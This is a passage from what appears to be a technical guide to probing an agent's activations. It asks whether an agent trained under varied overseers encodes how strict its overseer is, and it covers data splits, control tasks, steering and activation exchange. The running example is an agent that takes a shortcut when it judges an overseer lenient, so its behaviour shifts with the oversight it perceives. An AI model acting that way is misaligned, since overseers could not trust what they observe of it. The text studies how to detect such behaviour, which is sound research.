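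*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey sampling for how much such clustering reduces the effective sample size. If observations from the same source have correlation $\rho$ and each source supplies $\bar n$ of them, the effective sample size is the number of observations divided by $1+\rho(\bar n-1)$. With a correlation of 0.1, the 100,000 steps are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and recording another 100,000 from the same sources would barely change that.

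Medical studies show that splitting such data at random can greatly understate the error rate on new people. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers to recognize activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors. With two people in the data, the error rate was 2% when recordings of the same person appeared in both the training and test sets, and 27% when the test person was not in the training set.

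*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to check whether a classifier is recognizing individuals instead of detecting disease. The check shuffles the diagnoses among people, giving all of one person's recordings the same label, so that the labels are unrelated to disease. With voice recordings from 22 people and a random split, classifiers still reached an average AUROC of about 0.95 by recognizing the speakers. They scored no better with the real diagnoses. An overseer experiment can use the same check by shuffling the labels "strict" and "lenient" among the overseers.

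The remedy is to fit the probe on some overseers and test it on others. Mon-Williams and colleagues split their data by episode instead. For each combination of partner speeds, they used 16 of the 20 episodes to fit the probe and 4 to test it. The cooking agent had not trained with these partners, but the probe was fitted on every combination, so it may have learned to identify particular partners rather than speed in general.

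Comparing scores from a random split and an overseer split on the same data is an easy way to measure leakage, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends. The gap can be small. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe for errors in worked problems scored 0.995 with a random split and 0.996 with a split that kept all versions of a problem together.

Holding out one overseer at a time biases the probe against the held-out overseer's label. With six strict and six lenient overseers, leaving out Maria, who is strict, means fitting the probe on five strict and six lenient ones. A probe with no information will lean toward "lenient" and get Maria wrong. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this effect on random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. Holding out one example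 of each class brought the average back to 0.50.

The held-out pair should also share a style, so that style and strictness stay unrelated in the fitting data. Suppose there are two strict and two lenient overseers in each of three styles, and the experimenter holds out a curt strict one and a chatty lenient one. Most of the remaining curt overseers are lenient and most of the remaining chatty ones are strict, so a probe that reads only style gets both held-out overseers wrong. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes the same failure in a brain-imaging design that balanced the order of two conditions across the experiment but not within each split. With no real effect in the data, accuracy was 0% rather than the chance level of 50%.

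### Comparison policies

With a sound split, the experimenter can show that a probe generalizes to new overseers, but not that randomized-overseer training produced the information the probe detects. To test that, the experimenter needs to repeat the probing on comparison policies, which are networks with a different training history or none.

**Probing an untrained network** tests whether the architecture and input alone make strictness decodable. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows that training can add little to what probes recover. For every molecular property, probes on an untrained network scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586.

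**A network trained under a single overseer** has learned to manage folders and read remarks but has not practiced telling overseers apart. If strictness is as decodable from this network, when tested with the full range of overseers, as from the network trained with randomized overseers, ordinary task learning explains the result.

**A network trained with overseers whose type never affects the best action** receives the same variety of remarks but cannot earn more reward by acting on them. It tests whether exposure to varied remarks is enough to produce an internal estimate of the overseer. In the numerical example, lowering the lenient overseers' reward for the shortcut from +1 to 0.2 creates this condition. The experimenter should confirm that the incentive is gone, because small details of a task can change it. Mon-Williams and colleagues noticed that when they made their main cooking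 agent faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities.

**A network given the overseer's type as input** tests the probing method. If a probe can't find strictness in this network, the problem is probably the choice of layer, the number of episodes or how the probe was fitted. The probe's accuracy should be high from the first step and stay flat. If the main agent's curve has the same shape, the episodes probably contain a label that the experimenter overlooked.

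The last comparison is a classifier that sees only the observations or text, not the activations. It should perform at chance when given only what precedes the overseer's first remark. Its accuracy given only the latest remark shows how much a policy without memory could know about the overseer. It should do no better than the ideal observer when given all remarks so far. If it does better, the wording of the remarks is leaking information about strictness.

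### A plan for twelve overseers

The folder agent trains with the payoffs and objection rates from the numerical example. A program creates a new overseer for every training episode, drawing strictness, style and stock phrases independently, so no phrase reveals strictness. The experimenter then writes twelve test overseers that do not appear in training. Each has its own stock phrases and never gives a name.

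| | Curt | Chatty | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Maria, Nadia | Ana, Piotr | Grace, Samir |
| Lenient | Leo, Ruth | Tom, Yuki | Omar, Elsa |

1. **Rehearse the analysis.** Görgen and colleagues advise running the planned analysis on the design variables before collecting any data. Style and task, in place of activations, should give 50% accuracy, and strictness itself should give 100%. Simulated log-odds after five remarks should give about 82.5%, the ideal observer's accuracy.

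2. **Collect the episodes.** Prepare 100 folder jobs, 25 from each of four kinds of task, and run every job under all twelve overseers. This gives 1,200 episodes with an identical mix of tasks for each overseer. Each episode lasts 20 routine steps, the reward stays hidden, and no overseer can end it early.

3. **Make the replays.** Choose one recorded episode of each job and replay it with remarks from each of the twelve overseers, for another 1,200 runs. For the test of order, replay the first five steps of each with the ten arrangements of three objections.

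4. **Record the activations.** Save them before the first remark and after remarks 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, each time before the agent chooses its next action. The recording before the first remark should carry no information about strictness. In a recurrent agent, save the layer that feeds the memory, the hidden state and the last layer before the action. The layer that feeds the memory sees only the current observation, so it shows what is available without memory.

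In a language model, the experimenter should save the activations from every layer at the last position before the model's reply. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that probe accuracy for unstated goals jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through a six-layer network. In Jayabahu's experiments, a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4, while a bit the model had to infer could not be read above chance through layer 16.

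5. **Log everything else.** For each step, store the remark, whether it was an objection, the agent's action, the hidden reward and the ideal observer's log-odds. For each episode, store the overseer, style, task and job.

6. **Split by overseer.** Hold out one strict and one lenient overseer of the same style. There are twelve such pairs, and each leaves 1,000 episodes for fitting and 200 for testing. Compute any rescaling of the activations from the fitting episodes alone. Then hold out each style in turn, with all four of its overseers. In the replays, the versions of one job must stay together as well, so test only on jobs that the fitting data leave out.

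7. **Repeat with the comparison policies.** Train five copies of the main agent and of each trained comparison policy from different random starting points, and create five untrained networks. A claim about the effect of training rests on the number of networks, not overseers, and Mon-Williams and colleagues kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen layout. Feed all 25 networks the same replayed histories, because an untrained agent acting for itself would wander into quite different situations. Only the network told the type gets an extra input, a strict or lenient flag that matches the overseer in the replay.

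## Training the linear probe and judging its accuracy

The experimenter now has 1,200 live episodes, 1,200 replays, and activations saved at six points in each. The experimenter next fits a probe to these activations to distinguish strict from lenient overseers, then interprets its score.

### Two ways to fit the probe

To fit the logistic-regression probe $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$ to the activations $h_i$ from each episode $i$, the experimenter finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

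$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a strict overseer and 0 for a lenient one. The first part is the average cost of the probe's errors. Giving the wrong type a probability of 0.9 costs 2.30 and giving it 0.6 costs 0.92, so confident mistakes are expensive. The second part penalizes large weights, which is called L2 regularization, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

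The penalty on large weights matters because each probe learns from only ten overseers. With a hidden state of 128 numbers, the size in Mon-Williams and colleagues' cooking agent, a linear probe can split ten overseers into almost any two groups by fitting details specific to each overseer. The penalty makes the probe rely more on large differences between the two groups and less on small peculiarities of individual overseers.

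Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this kind of probe on two language models. They took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They trained the probe to predict whether that answer would be correct. To choose $\alpha$, they tried eight values from 0.0001 to 1,000 on part of the fitting data they had set aside. The folder experiment can choose $\alpha$ the same way by setting aside overseers. With Maria and Leo held out for testing, the experimenter sets aside another pair from the remaining ten, repeats this with several different pairs, picks the $\alpha$ that works best across them, and refits the probe on all ten.

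A difference-of-means probe is simpler. It uses the vector between the two groups' average activations,

$$v=\bar h_{\text{strict}}-\bar h_{\text{lenient}},$$

and classifies an episode as strict if $v\cdot\big(h-\tfrac12(\bar h_{\text{strict}}+\bar h_{\text{lenient}})\big)$ is positive, meaning that $h$ lies on the strict side of the midpoint.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find quite different directions. Suppose one activation rises with both strictness and folder size, and another rises only with folder size. Logistic regression gives the second activation a negative weight, because subtracting it removes the effect of folder size from the first. The difference of means gives it no weight, since strict and lenient overseers get the same folders. Logistic regression will usually predict better, but its weights don't show how the agent's state differs between strict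 and lenient overseers.

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the cosine between the logistic regression weights and the activation pattern that distinguished the two classes across 150 probes. A cosine of 1 means the two have the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The median was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. When they used the difference of means instead of the logistic weights, the median was 0.99 for both models. The difference of means also changed less when they refitted it on other questions. The experimenter should therefore compute both, using logistic regression to measure accuracy and the difference of means as a candidate direction for interventions.

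### Which layer, and when

The experimenter should also choose the layer using only data from the fitting overseers. If the experimenter tries every layer on the held-out pair and reports the best, the score will be too high. Neighboring layers may differ little in score. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared three late layers in each of two models, and the average AUROC varied across those layers by 0.019 in one model and 0.002 in the other.

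In a recurrent folder agent, the limit on probe accuracy depends on the layer. A probe on the layer that feeds the memory should never exceed 70%, the accuracy an ideal observer would reach from the latest remark alone. A probe on the hidden state can reach up to 82.5% after five remarks. The limit may be lower for the last layer before the action, because that layer may keep only what the agent needs for its next decision.

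The experimenter fits a separate probe at each of the six recorded points. Before the first remark, accuracy should be within about 3 percentage points of 50% with 1,200 episodes. If the agent uses all the evidence, accuracy should then rise toward the ideal observer's, which is 70% after one remark and 97.3% after twenty. A score of 60% before the first remark indicates a fault in the design, such as different folders for strict overseers. A curve that stays at 70% suggests the network keeps information about only the latest remark, and one that levels off at 85% suggests it gradually loses information about older ones.

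The probe fitted at step 20 is also worth testing on activations from step 5. If it still works, the agent represents strictness along much the same direction throughout the episode. If it fails while the probe fitted at step 5 succeeds, information about strictness is present at both steps but in different forms.

### Checking the score against the ceiling

Probe accuracy well above 82.5% after five remarks suggests a leak. The ideal observer's accuracy on these episodes will differ slightly from 82.5% by chance, so the experimenter should calculate it from the recorded log-odds and compare the probe's accuracy with that figure.

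The other recordings help find the source of the extra evidence. If a probe on the layer that feeds the memory exceeds 70% accuracy, the wording of the latest remark probably reveals which overseer is present. If a probe on the hidden state exceeds the ceiling in live episodes but not in the replays, where only the remarks differ between overseers, the source is something else, such as the folders.

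A score slightly below the ceiling is weak evidence of how good the agent's estimate is. In about 22% of episodes, there are exactly two objections in five steps, and that count makes "strict" only slightly more likely than "lenient". A probe that labels all of these episodes lenient still scores 81.2%.

Probes often score far below the ceiling. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on text from a second model that the experimenters had steered through eight hidden states. A linear probe identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the optimal observer. Only the observer had direct access to the steered model, so part of the gap may come from evidence that the trained model never had.

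### Ranking the strictness split among all 462

A good score on held-out overseers could still be a coincidence, since there are only twelve overseers and any two groups of six will differ in some way. The experimenter can check this by comparing the probe's score when the overseers are split by strictness with its score for every other split into two groups of six. There are 462 such splits, including the one by strictness.

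For each split, the experimenter labels half the overseers A and the other half B, holds out one overseer from each half, fits a probe on the remaining ten and tests it on the held-out two. The split's score is the average over all 36 possible held-out pairs. If strict versus lenient ranks first of the 462 splits, the p-value is 1/462, or about 0.002, the smallest the test can give. This is the chance of ranking first if strictness mattered no more than any other division. If it ranks third, the p-value is about 0.006.

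The test distinguishes activations that encode strictness from those that only identify the overseer, because the probe has to classify overseers it wasn't trained on. If the activations identify each overseer, perhaps by a stock phrase, but place the twelve at random relative to one another, a probe trained on all twelve can learn any of the 462 splits. With two held out, the probe should average no better than chance on those two, and the split by strictness should be no more likely than any other to rank first in accuracy.

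In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used this approach on recordings from monkeys' brains. Their task had eight kinds of trial, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. They point out that if the brain's responses to the eight kinds were random, a linear classifier could learn every division but would not generalize to kinds of trial left out of the fitting. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, almost all 35 divisions were decodable from one monkey's brain activity while it viewed the cue, but far fewer generalized. The rule the monkey had to follow was decodable during that period, but accuracy on held-out kinds of trial was at chance.

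The split by strictness may score only slightly higher than the others. In 36 of the other splits, a single strict overseer has changed places with a lenient one, so ten of the twelve labels are still right and the probe should do fairly well. If the agent represents style strongly, splits that divide the styles unevenly may also score differently from those that divide them evenly, regardless of how the agent represents strictness. A fairer comparison uses only the 108 splits with two overseers of each style on each side, which raises the smallest possible p-value to 1/108, or about 0.009.

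### Holding the latest remark fixed

Strict overseers object more often, so their latest remark is more likely to be an objection. A probe could beat chance on held-out overseers even if the network stored only that remark, and strictness might well rank first. To test whether the network combines evidence from several remarks, the experimenter takes only episodes in which the fifth remark was an objection and checks whether the probe's output, $w\cdot h+b$, rises with the number of earlier objections.

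| Objections among the first four remarks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds using all five remarks | −1.67 | 0.12 | 1.91 | 3.70 | 5.49 |
| Log-odds using only the fifth remark | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Replacing a quiet step with an objection raises the ideal observer's log-odds by 1.79, because the objection adds 1.10 and the quiet step would have subtracted 0.69. The probe's output may rise by less simply because the penalty keeps its weights small, so it is better to compare the effects of the five objections with one another. For the ideal observer, all five count equally. In a network that retains 80% of its memory from one step to the next, the first would count only 41% as much as the fifth.

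*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar test. The researchers gave language models sequences from processes with hidden states and probed the models' activations for the belief an ideal observer would hold about the current state. To test whether the activations reflected the whole history or only short-range patterns, they also used sequences that preserved only the short-range patterns. The activations contained information about the belief beyond what correlations between neighboring symbols could provide.

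### Control tasks and selectivity

A related problem is that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they created a control task by assigning each word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo would not be expected to encode these random labels, so a probe could only learn them by memorizing the label for each word.

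A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Penalizing large weights could make probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably help.

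Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may simply come from making individual words easier to recognize.

For the folder agent, individual overseers correspond to distinct words, and the other 461 ways of splitting the overseers are control tasks. If a strictness probe scores 80% on new episodes with familiar overseers and the other splits average 75%, most of its success could come from recognizing individual overseers. Memorization can't help with held-out overseers, so the control score is of little use there. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the control probes did worse than a constant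 guess when the test items were all new, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For held-out overseers, the experimenter should report accuracy rather than selectivity.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested probes for an object's color in six models. The probes included the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in every model, but control probes did as well or better, so the researchers rejected all six results. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, hidden states from early in the reasoning were more likely to produce a correct answer, so the probe might have been detecting position alone. To check, they shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher by 0.28 on average in one model and 0.26 in the other. In the folder experiment, shuffling the strictness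 labels among episodes where the agent asked the same number of questions would show how much a probe could learn from that number.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on a control task and so appeared to be the least selective one tested, although other evidence pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that activations may contain what a probe needs for the control task, even though the task's labels are random. For example, a random split of the overseers might put most of the curt ones in one group. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so the control task is a poor match for the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to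 describe the labels given the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score, even if it ends up accurate.

### Decoding and estimation

Even a probe that memorizes nothing may do part of the computation attributed to the agent. After five remarks with $n$ objections, the ideal observer's log-odds are $1.79\,n-3.47$, a linear function of $n$. Suppose a network stores each of the five remarks in its own activation, as 1 for an objection and 0 otherwise, and never adds them up. A linear probe can give each activation a weight of 1.79 and set the constant to −3.47. Its output then equals the ideal observer's log-odds and it passes all three checks, even though the network only stored the remarks and the probe computed the estimate from them.

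Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this mistake the readout fallacy. A network that merely copies its inputs contains everything a decoder needs to compute the ideal observer's posterior. They propose also checking whether the raw inputs can still be decoded, which would show that the network hasn't compressed them. If a network keeps only an estimate computed from its inputs, two histories that lead to the same posterior should produce the same internal state. They applied this test to small networks trained on simple estimation problems, including recurrent ones that tracked a drifting quantity through 40 noisy measurements. They concluded that these networks mostly re-encode their inputs, although earlier work had suggested that such networks represent posteriors.

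The replays with three objections in five steps make this test possible for the folder agent. Each step is an objection in six of the ten arrangements, so a probe trained to predict whether the second remark was an objection can score 60% by always predicting yes. If it can't do better, the network has probably reduced the remarks to something like a count. If it scores 95%, the network still holds a record of them. The network may also hold an estimate in a weaker sense that Kalburge and Lengyel recognize, in which a linear readout can extract the posterior but the network keeps other details. A linear probe can't distinguish this from a record of the remarks alone, because it can calculate the log-odds from either.

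Probing an untrained network shows how much information can be decoded without any learning. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to predict rewards in two tasks previously given to mice. Training raised the share of variance in the ideal observer's beliefs that a linear readout could explain from 38% to 61% in one task and from 41% to 67% in the other, so more than half of the final figure in each task was available from random weights.

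*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) found no such gain. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict sequences from a process with four hidden states almost as well as possible. When the symbols revealed the state fairly clearly, a linear probe explained 92.5% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs. But the probe's error was nearly as low on an untrained transformer, and a probe that saw only the last four symbols had slightly lower error.

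Decoding which overseer is present does not show that the agent uses that information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed a language model's activations and asked the model where the disturbance was. A linear probe could recover information about the location even when the model answered incorrectly.

### The cooking agent and its partners

In Mon-Williams and colleagues' version of Overcooked, each partner had one cooldown for preparing ingredients and another for serving soup. A cooldown is the number of time steps the partner waited between actions. The researchers drew each cooldown independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 during training, and used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 for evaluation. Partners whose cooldowns were each 2 or 3 could therefore have appeared in both, although the researchers describe the evaluation partners as unseen.

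The agent had a cooldown of 2 and an extra action that set which job its partner worked on. The researchers compared this agent with three baselines:

- a network without memory, to test whether adapting to partners requires it
- a recurrent network trained with a single partner, to test the effect of variety
- a recurrent network trained with the full range of partners but unable to direct them, to test the effect of having a use for the information

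The main agent delivered more soup than the first two baselines and matched partners more closely to the job each did faster. In a separate experiment, the agent could see only its own square of the kitchen, and not its partner. Agents trained with varied partners still averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 after training with one partner and 1.08 without memory, so an agent can adapt to a partner from indirect evidence. These results all concern behavior rather than activations.

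To train the probes, the researchers recorded hidden states from the main agent and the two recurrent baselines in five kitchens. They trained a single linear layer to predict a partner's cooldown on one of the jobs from the averaged hidden states. Accuracy rose during the episode for all three networks, most for the agent that had trained with many partners and could direct them, and least for the one that couldn't direct them.

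This is good evidence that information about partners builds up during an episode and that how much builds up depends on training, but weaker evidence that the main agent estimates its partner's speeds. The agent tends to assign partners the job they do faster, so a memory of its own instructions would help a probe predict the cooldowns. The network that couldn't give instructions had no such memory, which might explain why it came last, behind even the network trained with a single partner. Replaying one history with the same instructions but different partner speeds would remove this cue.

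The researchers split the data by episode but didn't calculate how accurately an ideal observer could infer the cooldowns, so their curves can't be compared with the best achievable accuracy. Their random-number baseline doesn't show what an untrained network would retain.

### Neurons that register an expert

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by the Cultural General Intelligence Team, describes a probe for whether another agent is present at all. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which it doesn't know. An expert that knows the order is present for part of the episode. The trained agent follows the expert and continues the route after the expert leaves.

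The researchers ran the agent for 200 episodes and fitted a classifier to predict at each time step whether the expert was present. The classifier learned how much attention to give each of the 512 numbers in the agent's memory state, then applied a linear layer. More than 90% of the attention went to a few of these numbers, which the researchers call social neurons. They then replaced parts of the classifier's input with random values and found that the social neurons alone were enough to predict the expert's presence reliably.

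They found no social neurons in an agent trained without the extra objective of predicting the other player's relative position. That agent also ignored the expert and failed the task. This suggests that an objective that requires information about the overseer could produce a clear internal signal of the overseer where task reward alone does not.

Presence is much easier to detect than strictness, though, because the agent's sensors register the expert whenever nothing blocks the view. The researchers also appear to have split individual time steps at random between training and test data, so neighboring steps from one episode could be in both. The random replacements changed only the classifier's input, not the agent's actions.

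### When the probe finds nothing

If the strictness probe stays at 50% accuracy, the agent may still represent strictness in a way that a linear probe can't detect. For example, one activation might be +1 or −1 equally often under strict overseers and 0 under lenient ones. Its average is then zero for both groups, and no weighting of it separates them, but its square separates them perfectly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A small nonlinear probe is therefore a reasonable next step, but it can memorize more, so it needs the same held-out overseers and control splits.

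The information could also be in a layer the experimenter didn't record. In a language model, it may be in the activations for Maria's earlier messages rather than at the last position before the reply. The comparison network that receives the overseer's type as an input can help rule out a faulty probe.

Ten overseers may be too few to fit a probe that detects what strict overseers have in common. The experimenter can check by fitting probes on four, six, eight and ten overseers. If accuracy on held-out overseers is still rising at ten, adding more might produce a clear result. High accuracy on the overseers used for fitting but chance accuracy on held-out ones suggests that the agent distinguishes individual overseers, or that the probe has learned their quirks instead of their shared strictness.

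Mehrafarin and Konstas describe useful information that a linear probe almost entirely missed. On questions about cause and effect, their probe for one model had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance. They then used the same hidden states to build a separate direction for each question, contrasting states that had led to a correct answer with states that had not. Turning the model's activations toward these directions raised its accuracy from 56% to 86%. This method can't answer new questions, because building the directions requires knowing which states worked. But the result shows that information a probe fails to detect may still affect behavior.

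A probe's result, whether positive or negative, is much weaker evidence if the agent was trained against that probe, because training may have left the information in the agent in a form the probe can't detect.

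## Changing the representation and watching the behavior

The experimenter can intervene on the folder agent's activations in three ways to test whether the agent uses the strictness information a probe detects. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, activation exchange replaces them with activations from a matched episode, and erasure removes the information a linear probe could use to detect strictness.

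### The predicted switch at 0.35

Let $p$ be the agent's encoded probability that the overseer is strict. In the running example, careful work earns 0.3, and the shortcut is better only when $p$ is below 0.35. After two quiet steps, the ideal observer's value for $p$ is 0.2, so the agent should take the shortcut. If the experimenter raises the encoded probability to 0.8, the agent should work carefully instead.

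| Encoded probability of "strict" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added to the log-odds | 0 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Average reward from the shortcut | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

The agent should therefore switch a little over a quarter of the way through the push, measured in log-odds. A vector that merely disrupts the agent might also stop it from taking the shortcut, but would do so at that point only by coincidence.

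The switch point of 0.35 applies only to the last choice in an episode. Earlier, the shortcut may be worth trying because it reveals the overseer's type. With two folders left and a visible reward, trying the shortcut on the first folder earns $2-2.7p$ in total, compared with 0.6 for careful work on both, so the switch point rises to 0.52. The experimenter should therefore test the final choice.

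Training a second agent with different payoffs makes the test stronger. If lenient overseers give a reward of $r$ for the shortcut, the agent should switch at $p=(r-0.3)/(r+1)$, which is 0.48 when $r$ is 1.5. If one agent switches near 0.35 and the other near 0.48, the direction probably represents an estimate that each agent weighs against its payoffs. If the direction only discouraged shortcuts, there would be no reason to expect those two values.

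### Steering

Steering tests whether changing the encoded estimate is enough to change the behavior. It is the best method for finding where the behavior switches, because the experimenter can choose any steering strength.

1. Fit a regression probe, $\hat L = w\cdot h_t+b$, that predicts the ideal observer's log-odds in the replays.
2. Choose a direction $v$, such as the difference of means.
3. Pick a target $L^*$ for the log-odds and calculate the strength that makes the probe read it: $\alpha=(L^*-\hat L)/(w\cdot v)$.
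4. Replace $h_t$ with $h_t+\alpha v$ just before the choice, and record whether the agent takes the shortcut.
5. Repeat with other targets, using episodes from overseers whose data played no part in steps 1 and 2.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a similar calculation for robot policies, in which the push brings a probe's output to the value it should have in an altered scene. The probe's scale needs checking first because the penalty on large weights can compress its output, which would make every push stronger than intended.

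The direction that detects strictness best may not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three language models:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each group. A small $\lambda$ corrects for that variation, and a very large one gives the difference of means. The best probe directions detected truthfulness or sentiment with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means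 did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

Sadeghi and Becker made these comparisons using pushes with equal side effects, measured by how much each push changed the models' predictions on neutral text. Otherwise, a direction could look better just because it disturbed the model more. In the folder experiment, the side effect could be how much a push changes the agent's routine choices that strictness shouldn't affect, such as where to move a file.

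*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports on probes restricted to directions that strongly affect later computation. These probes were substantially better for steering than unrestricted probes, though their median accuracy was lower (90.4% versus 93.8%).

### The response curve

The experimenter plots the share of episodes in which the agent takes the shortcut against the encoded probability of "strict", from well below 0.2 to above 0.8. If the agent samples its actions, the curve will fall gradually, so the switch point is defined as where the fitted curve crosses 50%. If the curve falls at 0.35, the agent is probably using the estimate in roughly the way that maximizes its expected payoff. If the curve falls steadily across the whole range, the estimate affects the agent's behavior, but the agent uses it less efficiently. A curve that drops only when the edit is extremely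 strong suggests that the edit is damaging the network.

The closest published example concerns confidence rather than overseers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked language models multiple-choice questions that the models could decline to answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%, and its likelihood of answering changed gradually around that point.

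In another model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers built a steering vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions and tested it on 500 others. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

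That distinction matters for the folder agent too, because a push might change its estimate of strictness or make it more inclined to ask. The evidence from Gemma doesn't fully separate the two kinds of effect. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in declining, so their vector may partly encode the decision to decline. A strictness vector from live episodes would have a similar flaw if the agent asks strict overseers more questions, so the replays are a better source.

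### Why the effect should fade

A single push changes the agent's starting estimate, and the overseer's later behavior should then outweigh it. Suppose the experimenter raises the encoded probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and the overseer stays quiet. The probability falls to 0.67, 0.50 and then 0.33 over the next three steps, and at 0.33 the agent should go back to taking the shortcut.

The push would still be visible in the activations. Without the push, the probability after those three steps would be 0.03 instead of 0.33, and the gap in log-odds would still be 2.77 if the network kept all its evidence. So behavior can recover while the probe's reading remains too high. A reactive policy should recover at the first quiet step. If the agent stays cautious for the rest of the episode despite a run of quiet steps, the push has probably done something other than change a running estimate.

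Repeating the push at every step would hide this pattern, because each repetition adds 2.77 and a quiet step removes only 0.69. Language models need different treatment because they can look back at the overseer's earlier messages, which may make a push at one word wear off immediately. Researchers who steer a language model, for example to reduce its awareness of a grader, often repeat the push at each new word.

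### Activation exchange

Steering can create activations that never occur naturally. An exchange uses activations from a real run, so it is better for testing whether the actual differences between strict and lenient episodes affect behavior. The replays supply matched pairs, such as Maria's and Tom's versions of the same job. The experimenter runs Tom's version up to a choice, copies in the hidden state from Maria's version at the same step, and lets the agent continue.

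A recurrent agent's only memory is its hidden state. If we replace all of it with the hidden state from Maria's version and keep the current observation the same, the agent must behave as it does in Maria's version. The exchange therefore checks the software and measures how much the past remarks affect this choice. If the agent behaves the same in both versions, there is no effect for a strictness estimate to explain.

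The informative step is to exchange only the part along one direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula

$$h'=h^{\text{Tom}}+\big(v\cdot h^{\text{Maria}}-v\cdot h^{\text{Tom}}\big)\,v.$$

Suppose the agent takes the shortcut with probability 0.9 in Tom's version and 0.1 in Maria's. Exchanging the whole state changes the log-odds of the shortcut by 4.39. If exchanging the strictness direction alone lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the log-odds change by 3.04, or 69% of the full effect. Exchanging that one direction would then reproduce most of the influence of past remarks on this choice.

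A part can also have a larger effect than the whole. If the same exchange lowered the probability to 0.02, the change would be 6.09, or 139% of the full effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part has a larger effect than the whole only when the remainder pushes the output in the opposite direction, so a larger effect doesn't mean that the direction isolates the concept better.

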